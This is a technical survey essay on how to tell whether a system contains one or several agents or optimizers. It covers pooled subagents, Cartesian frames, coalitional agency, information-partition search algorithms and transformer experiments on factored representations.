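Different sets of subagents can pool to the same distribution P because their disagreements can cancel. To construct such a set, we start with copies of P and multiply the probabilities in each copy by different factors, chosen so that their weighted product is 1 for every outcome. We then rescale each copy so that its probabilities sum to 1. For example, a fair coin is the equal-weight pool of two agents that give heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.9 and 0.1. With three equally weighted subagents, the probabilities can be 4/5, 2/3 and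 1/9, because the odds of heads are 4, 2 and 1/8, which multiply to 1.

A distribution over outcomes doesn't determine how many agents produced it. The coin could have two subagents, three or a million, and we couldn't tell which from how often it lands heads. The problem is less extreme for committees, because their preferences at least set a minimum number of members.

Requiring every subagent to gain doesn't always exclude the artificial ones. It excludes all the coin's subagents, because a fair coin already has the highest possible entropy, but in other cases it doesn't limit the number of subagents. In the pair where each agent gains 0.04, we can replace one agent with two slightly different versions of itself whose differences cancel. If the differences are small enough, both versions still gain, because the welfare gap changes continuously with the agent's distribution. We can repeat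 this split as many times as we like.

Whether a group benefits its members can also depend on how finely we divide it. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a person may benefit from joining a productive team even though the part of them that wants to sleep is worse off.

They also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite character. They treat helpful and hostile personas as members of a pool. If someone increases the helpful persona's weight but the model's overall behaviour has to stay nearly the same, either similar personas must lose weight or an opposed one must gain it. If there is only one opposed persona and no similar persona loses weight, the opposed persona's weight must rise once the increase in the helpful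 persona's weight is large enough compared with the permitted change in behaviour.

This result holds for any set of subagents that pool to the model, so it can't show that a network contains such personas. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the names as heuristic labels for parts of the probability model, which need not correspond to anything identifiable inside the network.

### Agents at every level

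Companies contain departments, which contain people, and each of these may be worth treating as an agent. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls an agent composed of other agents a superagent, and argues that we lack a good mathematical theory of them. His practical test, an approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether it is useful to explain the collective's behaviour by its beliefs and goals. It usually is for a company, but usually not for a crowd in a shopping centre.

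Kulveit wants a theory that represents superagents and subagents as the same kind of object. It should also represent their beliefs and goals, and describe conflicts between levels, such as a superagent gaining power at its subagents' expense. A committee with vetoes fails the first requirement because its members have utility functions but the committee itself may not. A contract can give it one. Pooling distributions meets this requirement because the result is another distribution. But the weights in a pool are fixed, so its members cannot bargain, lie or threaten to leave.

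Kulveit mentions Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as a step in the right direction, but thinks they are better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. A frame has a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a rule for which world results from each combination. We can picture it as a table in which the agent chooses the row and the environment chooses the column.

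Suppose Ann and Ben can each push a stalled car or not, and it may or may not rain. Ann's table has two rows, one for each of her options, and four columns, because her environment includes Ben's choice and the weather. Ben's table is similar, with Ann's choice and the weather in the columns. Garrabrant's tensor product combines the two tables into a frame for a team. The team has four options, one for each pair of choices, and its environment should contain only the weather.

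The definition does this without requiring us to specify which parts of the environment are people. Let A be Ann's options and E her environment's, and let B be Ben's options and F his environment's. A column of the team's table is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E. For every a in A and b in B, a and h(b) in Ann's table must produce the same world as b and g(a) in Ben's. Ann's environment must therefore include whatever Ben chooses, and Ben's must include whatever Ann chooses. Only the weather can still vary, so the team's table has two columns, one for rain and one for no rain.

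Ann is a subagent of this team because we can describe her situation in two stages. Her choice and Ben's determine the team's choice, and the team's choice and the weather then determine the world. Garrabrant's general definition requires such a description, up to a suitable equivalence.

The tensor product can also show that two descriptions are incompatible. If Ann and Ben each have complete control over the same lamp, Ann could choose "on" while Ben chooses "off". No world fits both tables, so the team's table has no columns. This resembles Chiribella's requirement that separate agents shouldn't control the same dial. But the definition doesn't include what Ann and Ben want, so they form a team even if Ann wants the car to move and Ben wants it to stay still.

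A reviewer of Kulveit's essay suggested a test that involves goals. Under this test, an agent's decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utility function makes it better than every other available decision. A group shows collective intent if its joint decision passes the same test.

Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Flipping can be the only best choice for a player who wants to match the other, if that player expects the other to pick the opposite side whenever the player chooses heads or tails outright. So each player can show intent individually, even though the pair can't show it jointly. When both flip, all four combinations are equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four combinations' utilities. That average can't be higher than the largest of the four, and the pair could have chosen that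 combination directly.

The test gives a definite answer, but it is too permissive for deciding whether a group is one agent. If one player chooses heads and the other tails, the pair passes, because some utility function assigns value only to that combination.

### Merging without trust

Wentworth and Lorell's contract leads to a single utility function if the members keep to it. Richard Ngo, one of Lee's coauthors, doubts that this is the right ideal for groups that can't rely on such commitments. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggests that an agent's goals might not merge into one because preserving one's goals is useful for achieving almost any goal.

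Ngo illustrates the difficulty with Alice and Bob, who each care only about how much cake they get and value each extra slice as much as the last. If they merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care how the cake is divided, so a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin to decide whose utility counts, but the loser would then have reason to break the agreement.

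One reply was that Alice and Bob can both benefit from a merger with equal weights if the cost of supplying them varies. Suppose a day's budget buys two cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply that day or one cake for the other, and each is equally likely to be cheaper. If they split the budget evenly, each averages 0.75 cakes a day. If the merged agent spends it all on whoever is cheaper, each averages 1.

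Ngo accepted the calculation but not the conclusion, because Alice and Bob would each have an incentive to lie about the costs, and either would want to leave on learning that the other would be cheaper to feed from then on. An outsider could also sell cakes cheaply on condition that only Alice ate them, which would divert Bob's share of the budget to her. The disagreement therefore depends on how well the members can verify each other's claims and enforce promises. If enforcement is perfect, the case for a single utility function is strong.

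Where enforcement is weak, Ngo suggests that agents should agree on a procedure in which each does best by acting honestly. In the classic example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece. For more complicated agents, Ngo proposes prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values. He hopes we could then treat the market's prices as the group's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. This is still a conjecture without a precise statement or proof.

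Ngo also suggests that agents in general are coalitions of this kind. An objection raised in 2025 is that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends. Some capable agents also have no obvious subagents, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed formula. Ngo replied that the division ends at very simple agents, such as one that picks up a cup within the next second, for which there is little difference between planning and following a habit.

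The critic also argued that the better subagents work together, the less reason there is to count them as separate agents rather than as parts of one. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, each with a specialized job and unable to survive alone. The colony acts so much like one animal that knowing its composition hardly helps predict what it will do.

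*Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of informal notes, reports a private conversation in which Ngo suggested a stricter standard for counting subagents. A part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. John and David meet this standard because they would negotiate a different contract if they expected different offers. The two invented subagents of a fair coin do not, because nothing in the coin would change its behaviour in response to anything. To apply the standard, we have to find the parts first and then change their circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do with the mouse and the cheese.

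## Do the criteria work in large systems?

Most of the examples so far contain two or three optimizers whose parts we knew from the start. A crowded board, a brain or a trained neural network can have thousands of interacting parts, and we may not know which of them belong to the same optimizer.

### Crowded boards

Suppose a Game of Life board is 10,000 cells wide and 10,000 high, and 100 small patterns stand on it in an evenly spaced ten-by-ten grid. Neighbours are about 1,000 cells apart, so the distance theorem, which needs a gap of more than 2n for n steps, guarantees about 500 steps of separation. With 10,000 patterns, the gaps shrink to 100 cells and the guarantee to about 50 steps. In general, k evenly spaced patterns on a board of width L get about

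L / (2√k)

steps, so four times as many patterns have half as long. In three dimensions, it takes eight times as many to halve the time.

Even spacing is the best case. If 100 patterns land at random, the closest two are typically about 60 cells apart, which guarantees about 30 steps without interaction. If 10,000 land at random, about a dozen pairs start within two cells of each other, even if we count each pattern as a single cell. These pairs can interact at once. Finite patterns spread through empty space at less than the speed of light, so the longer of these times roughly doubles, but only while the space between the patterns stays empty.

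A fast optimizer can finish within such a period. An eater recovers from a glider in four steps, but the glider takes four steps to travel each cell. An eater can absorb a glider and recover within 50 steps only if the glider starts within about eleven cells of it, so the guarantee doesn't cover contexts in which the glider starts farther away.

Still lifes such as blocks remain independent after the guarantee no longer applies, but we have to know how they behave to establish that. In a crowded system, we therefore have to test the influences themselves.

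### Tracing the influences

If we already know which parts influence which, the task is easy even for a very large system. We draw an arrow from each part to every part it influences, then find the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which every part influences every other, directly or through other parts. A computer can do this in time proportional to the number of parts plus the number of arrows.

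A strongly connected component with no arrows coming in from outside is an independent component in the sense of Luo and colleagues, and it contains no smaller independent component.

If we shrink each strongly connected component to a point, the remaining arrows form no loops, so we can arrange the points in layers, with every arrow leading from an earlier layer to a later one. Luo and colleagues also use graph theory to sort groups of agents into layers. Their general method takes exponential time to check which results each group can secure alone, and the layers reduce that work.

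Suppose rooms A and B each have a heater that affects the room's temperature and a thermostat that makes the temperature affect the heater. A display in the hall shows the temperature of room A. The strongly connected components are room A with its heater, room B with its heater, and the display. If a fan blows air from room A into room B, the components stay the same, even though room A now affects room B. But if a crack under the door also lets air back into room A, however little, the two rooms merge into one component.

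In a large system, such mergers are hard to avoid. If each of a million parts influences two others on average, with the influences placed at random, about 63 per cent of the parts belong to a single strongly connected component. A part belongs to it if the chains of influence leading into and out of the part both spread widely, and each does so with probability 0.797. Real influences are usually more local, but locality doesn't prevent mergers. In a row of a million touching cups of tea, each cup directly influences only its neighbours, yet the whole row is one component.

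We could ignore arrows below some cutoff strength, which near-decomposability justifies for a limited time. For the four cups joined by a thin wire, any cutoff between 1 and 20 per cent gives the same two pairs. But in a system whose arrows range continuously from very weak to very strong, the number of groups depends on the cutoff. Weak arrows can also add up, so many arrows below the cutoff may together have a larger effect than one above it.

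### The number of possible divisions

Instead of asking whether any influence crosses a boundary, we can measure how much crosses it and look for the boundary where the amount is smallest. The difficulty is the number of boundaries. Each of n parts can go on either side, which gives 2ⁿ assignments. Swapping the sides gives the same division, and one division puts everything on the same side, so there are

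2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

ways to split the system in two. That is 524,287 for 20 parts, over 500 million for 30 and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. If we allow more than two groups, 12 parts already have more than four million divisions.

Neuroscientists have worked on this search because of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. The theory holds that a conscious system must carry information as a whole that its parts would not carry separately. To measure this, its proponents calculate how much information would be destroyed by cutting the system in two. They look for the cut that destroys the least, called the minimum information partition. Cutting between two independent halves destroys no information. We can use the same search to divide a system without accepting the theory's claims about consciousness.

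The simplest measure of the loss is the mutual information between the two sides. Suppose coin 2 copies coin 1 correctly nine times out of ten, and coin 4 copies coin 3 equally reliably. Four coins have seven possible divisions:

| Division | Information lost |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 | 0 bits |
| Any one coin from the other three (four ways) | 0.53 bits |
| 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, or 1 and 4 from 2 and 3 | 1.06 bits |

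### Queyranne's algorithm

Maurice Queyranne found a way to get the best division without trying them all. It works for measures that are submodular. If f(S) is the information lost by separating the group S from everything else, then f is submodular if, for any groups S and T,

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T).

The algorithm requires that adding a part to a small group raise f by at least as much as adding it to a larger group that contains the small one. It also requires f to be symmetric, meaning that f has the same value whichever of the two sides we call S. Mutual information has both properties.

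The algorithm orders the parts by starting with any part and repeatedly adding the part u for which f(W ∪ {u}) − f({u}) is smallest, where W is the set of parts already chosen. Queyranne proved that among all the divisions that separate the last two parts in this order, none is better than splitting off the last part alone.

We therefore record that division and its value, then merge the two parts. If the best division of the system separates the two parts, the one we recorded is equally good. If it keeps them together, merging them doesn't rule it out. We repeat this with one part fewer each time until only one remains, then choose the best of the recorded divisions.

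For the four coins, we can start with coin 1 and add coin 2 next, because the pair 1 and 2 shares no information with the rest. Coins 3 and 4 are tied, so we can put coin 4 last. We record 0.53 bits for splitting off coin 4, then glue it to coin 3. In the second round, we start again with coin 1, and the glued pair comes last. We record 0 bits for splitting it off, then glue coin 2 to it. The only division left is coin 1 against the other three, for which we record 0.53 bits. The lowest of the three values is 0 bits, which correctly separates coins 1 and 2 from coins 3 and 4.

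The number of evaluations grows roughly with the cube of the number of parts instead of doubling with each new part. A search through 20 parts takes 2,679 evaluations rather than 524,287.

Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, applied the algorithm to mutual information. Its results matched those of an exhaustive search for every size they could check, up to 16 variables. The algorithm took about a second for 40 variables, while an exhaustive search would have taken an estimated 123 days. For 1,000 variables, the algorithm took less than three hours.

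Hidaka and Oizumi also simulated a chain of 30 oscillators with an adjustable link between the twentieth and the twenty-first. The search tended to divide the chain at that link when it was weak, and did so less often as they strengthened it. We would want a test of independence to behave this way, although an oscillator of this kind need not have a target.

### When the measure includes time

Mutual information between simultaneous readings can miss a strong influence, as it does for the two variables that spiral towards their target. Other measures compare states at different times. Stochastic interaction measures how much harder it is to predict the next state when we predict each side only from its own present state. Geometric integrated information is similar but excludes correlations between the two sides' noise, so it comes closer to measuring only influence.

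Neither measure is submodular, so Queyranne's proof doesn't apply. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2017) still tested the algorithm on both, using networks of 14 variables, small enough for an exhaustive search, with 100 networks for each setting. For stochastic interaction, the algorithm found the best division every time. For geometric integrated information, it found the best division for every network with random links and for 97 per cent of those made of two separate blocks.

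When the algorithm failed, it found the second or third best division, and the information lost was close to the minimum. Kitazono and colleagues consider these errors harmless for measuring integrated information. But the errors are serious if we want to know where one system ends, because the algorithm split off a single variable when it should have separated the two blocks.

Larger networks have too many divisions to check them all, so the same study compared the algorithm with a random search that favours divisions with low losses. The two methods agreed in every trial, with 50 variables for stochastic interaction and 20 for geometric integrated information. They also agreed on stochastic interaction for all 15 one-minute recordings from 64 electrode channels on a monkey's brain. This is good evidence, but not proof, that both methods found the minimum. Extrapolating from their timings,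 Kitazono and colleagues estimate that the algorithm would take about 200 seconds for 100 variables, while an exhaustive search would take about 10²⁵ seconds, which is longer than the age of the universe.

### One part against all the others

Finding the cut with the smallest loss quickly is not much use if that cut divides the system in the wrong place. Suppose two groups share 3 bits of information with each other, while one part at the edge of the first group shares only 1 bit with everything else. The cut with the smallest loss removes that one part and leaves the two groups together. Such cuts tend to isolate a single part because a single part has little information to share.

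A common remedy is to divide the loss by the entropy of the side with less entropy. If the smaller group has an entropy of 12 bits and the part at the edge has 1 bit, the cut between the groups scores 3/12, or 0.25, and the cut that separates the part at the edge scores 1, so the cut between the groups is now better.

However, this correction can stop even mutual information from being submodular. In *Information integration in large brain networks*, Toker and Sommer (2019) tested Queyranne's algorithm on geometric integrated information with the correction. The algorithm found the best division in only 1 of 50 simulated networks with 14 nodes and 2 of 50 with 16 nodes. It split off a single node in about half of the networks, but that was the best division in only one of the 100.

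Toker and Sommer's own method, spectral clustering, treats the correlations between nodes as the strengths of links in a network. It looks for a cut through links whose combined strength is small compared with the total strength of the links on each side. They repeated this with different cutoffs for weak correlations and kept the division with the lowest corrected loss, which was the best possible division in 95 of the 100 small networks.

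They then simulated larger networks and severed each into two halves, so that the right division was known. They compared divisions using the Rand index, the fraction of node pairs that are together in both divisions or separated in both. Identical divisions score 1, and two random divisions into halves score about 0.5.

| Nodes | Networks scoring above 0.8, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37 |
| 100 | 39 |
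| 150 | 29 |
| 200 | 21 |
| 250 | 18 |
| 300 | 10 |

Even where the method found the wrong halves, the average information loss it calculated was within 0.001 bits of the loss across the actual cut. Toker and Sommer suggest that some large networks have several divisions across which almost no information flows. When Toker and Sommer gave the same networks simpler, linear dynamics, the method recovered the halves almost perfectly, so network size alone does not explain the errors.

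Recordings from one macaque's brain showed a similar ambiguity. Spectral clustering divided the left side of the cortex into a front and a back region. A ten-day random search found two other divisions whose losses were 0.0002 bits lower. By the Rand index, the three divisions were hardly more alike than random ones. If a system has several very different divisions that are almost equally good, the one with the lowest loss is a poor guide to how many parts the system has and where they lie.

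### Disagreement about two lamps

The choice of measure can matter even in a system with two parts. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) compares several versions of integrated information on such systems. One of these systems is equivalent to the two lamps that swap states at every step. The 2008, 2014 and 2023 versions give this pair a score of 2, the highest they give to any of the systems without an AND or OR rule.

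Griffith thinks the score should be zero, since each lamp receives all its information from one place and nothing combines it. In Griffith's view, a brain whose hemispheres only copied their states back and forth would not have one unified experience. Griffith measures synergy, the information that several sources give together but none gives alone. The swapping lamps have no synergy. A pair has positive synergy if each lamp turns on exactly when one of the two lamps is on and the other is off, because neither lamp's present state alone helps predict a lamp's next state, but both together determine it.

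Both measures classify two lamps that each keep their own state as separate. They differ on whether strong influence is enough to make two parts one, and a faster search cannot resolve that difference. The search is also harder under the 2023 version, because cuts can block influence in only one direction. The number of steps grows like n!, where n is the number of parts, and is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 parts.

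### Networks without a list of variables

All these searches start from a list of variables. In a trained neural network, we can see every number and connection, but the useful variables may be combinations of many numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes a sequence of symbols called tokens and predicts the next one. At each position in the sequence, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If the network contains separate parts, they may be directions in the space of these lists rather than individual numbers.

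The commenter's idea of orthogonal subspaces applies directly here. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They built sequences from five hidden random processes. Each process emits a symbol at every step, and the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The network receives only the token, with no indication that five symbols determined it.

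To predict the next token well, the network has to estimate the current state of each of the five processes. Each estimate takes two numbers. For a process with three hidden states, for example, the estimate is three probabilities that add up to one, so any two determine the third. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1, or 242.

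Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the stream, compared with 11 after training. By the same standard, a network that tracked every combination would have needed 135. Larger networks, with streams of up to 480 numbers, gave similar results, so the size of the stream doesn't explain why the trained network used so few dimensions.

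To test whether the five estimates were orthogonal, the experimenters varied the symbols from each process in turn while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions in the stream changed. The dimensions of the five resulting subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12. They were therefore close to orthogonal but overlapped slightly.

Two further experiments show that finding these subspaces doesn't establish that the processes are independent. In one, each process depended on those before it in a chain, and the network still tracked the five separately. Tracking them separately loses no information as long as each observed token lets the network update its five estimates separately, which can hold even when the processes influence each other.

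In the other experiment, a random token sometimes replaced the real one. Because the network could not distinguish random tokens from real ones, the best estimates for the five processes became correlated, and representing them separately reduced accuracy. At every noise level, the networks still settled into representations of about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, though these later expanded when there was more noise. Separate subspaces can therefore reflect a bias of the learning process as well as a division in the world.

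### Records of interacting agents

The five processes don't respond to each other in a loop. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on records of agents that do. Each agent is a small automaton that receives a symbol, updates its memory and emits a symbol in response, with some randomness. Two agents are in feedback when each one's output is the other's input.

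If the first agent has three memory states, and the second has three memory states and three possible actions, tracking all the combinations takes 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions. Tracking the agents separately takes 2 for the first and 8 for the second, or 10 altogether. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the separate estimates lose no information if the agents start out uncorrelated and the observer sees everything they emit. Although each agent strongly affects the other, the observer's record contains everything that passes between them, like the complete history of the corridor between the two rooms.

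In the trained network, a linear formula recovered the correct estimates for both agents almost perfectly from the residual stream. The experimenters also took the estimate for one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into that agent's subspace, leaving the other agent's estimate alone. The network's next prediction moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the altered estimate implied. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

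Tracking agents separately saves more dimensions as the number of agents grows. In a version of the game of telephone, each agent passes its output to the next through a central hub. Separate tracking takes 8 dimensions per agent, or 40 for five agents, while tracking every combination takes 9⁵ − 1, or 59,048. For three to five agents, the number of dimensions the network used was within one of the number predicted for separate tracking.

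This advantage can disappear when the record is incomplete, so the same two agents can look separable or entangled depending on what we record. In another experiment, separate tracking took 8 dimensions when the record showed both agents' outputs. When the record left out either agent's outputs, an ideal observer needed about 22, because the hidden exchanges made the estimates for the two agents depend on each other. Networks trained on the incomplete records also used more dimensions than those trained on the complete ones.

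Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint record of two variables could have come from two agents in feedback, each taking the other's output as its input. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of each entry given all the entries before it. One agent can therefore generate the first variable's entries from these conditional probabilities, and the other agent can generate the second's. Each agent has seen every earlier entry as either its own output or its input, so it only needs enough memory to store them. For example, if both variables record the same coin, one agent tosses it and the other copies the result.

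Being able to describe a system as two agents is therefore no evidence that it contains two. Such a description could count as evidence if the agents in it are small enough that tracking them separately takes far fewer dimensions than tracking them together. Even that may not single out one description, since a process can have several compact ones. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which of them a transformer would learn.

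### When the parts are recoverable

There is a mathematical theory of when data determine the hidden factors that produced them. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) considers factors that produce observations through a fixed process, as the objects in a scene produce an image. It defines independence by how the factors affect the observations, regardless of how often they occur together, so a desk and a computer can be independent even if every picture shows both.

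Their strictest criterion is that no two factors affect the same pixel. All the directions in which the hidden state can change form a graph, where two directions are linked if they affect a common pixel. The factors are the connected components of this graph. If no factor can be split into smaller pieces that affect separate pixels, any other description that satisfies the criterion must have the same factors, though it may name them differently or use a different scale or coordinates inside each one.

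Shadows, reflections and objects that partly hide each other violate this criterion, so Matthes and colleagues also prove results for weaker ones. One requires the true factors to give the sparsest description. Suppose one factor affects pixels 1 to 10 and another affects pixels 9 to 18, for 20 effects in total. If we replace the second factor with a mixture of both, the mixture affects at least 16 pixels, even if its effects on the two shared pixels cancel. The total rises to at least 26, so the original factors are sparser. But if the factors shared six of their ten pixels, a mixture could affect as few as eight, and the total could fall to 18.

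Another weaker criterion requires the factors' effects to add up, so that what one factor does to a pixel doesn't depend on the state of the other. Another requires only that the effects of different factors be perpendicular. Matthes and colleagues show that this is too weak without assumptions about how the factors are distributed, because even when the process preserves distances locally, the factors are determined only up to a linear transformation and a shift. This agrees with the example of the two cups, where the sum and difference of the temperatures are just as perpendicular as the temperatures themselves.

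Searching for the sparsest description is computationally intractable, so the experiments instead trained a network to reconstruct the data, with a penalty whenever different parts of its internal description affected the same output. The data came from artificial processes with two, three or five factors and an adjustable overlap. The method worked when the overlap was small, but as the overlap grew, more training runs ended with the wrong factors.

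These criteria leave out how the factors affect each other over time, which is essential for optimizers. Suppose two touching cups of tea each have their own thermometer. Each cup's temperature determines only one reading, so the cups pass the strictest criterion even though they exchange heat. Using the system's next state as the observation would expose the heat exchange. But two parts that swap values at every step would still pass, because each affects only one coordinate of the next state, namely the other part's.

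### Features, agents and optimizers

None of these studies separates one optimizer from another inside a network. Shai and colleagues' factors are random processes without targets. Ehrlich and colleagues' agents are automata that produced the training data. The network contains estimates of their states, but this doesn't mean it contains the automata themselves. Matthes and colleagues' factors are properties such as the position and colour of an object. The theory of pooled subagents concerns agents with goals, but it doesn't identify them with particular parts of a network.

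The experiments also relied on knowing the hidden processes in advance. To find the subspaces, the experimenters used the processes' true states or varied one process at a time. Nobody has this knowledge for a network trained on ordinary text. Ehrlich and colleagues regard finding the estimates without it as the pivotal next step, and suggest methods that break a network's activity into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A list of features would still not show which of them belong to the same optimizer.

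Their intervention, which changes one subspace and measures the effect on the network's next prediction, could be a starting point for a more direct test. To test for an optimizer, an experimenter would have to disturb the subspace and follow the network for longer, to see whether it returns to the same target after many different disturbances. To separate two optimizers, the experimenter would then have to repeat the disturbances in one while changing the state of the other.
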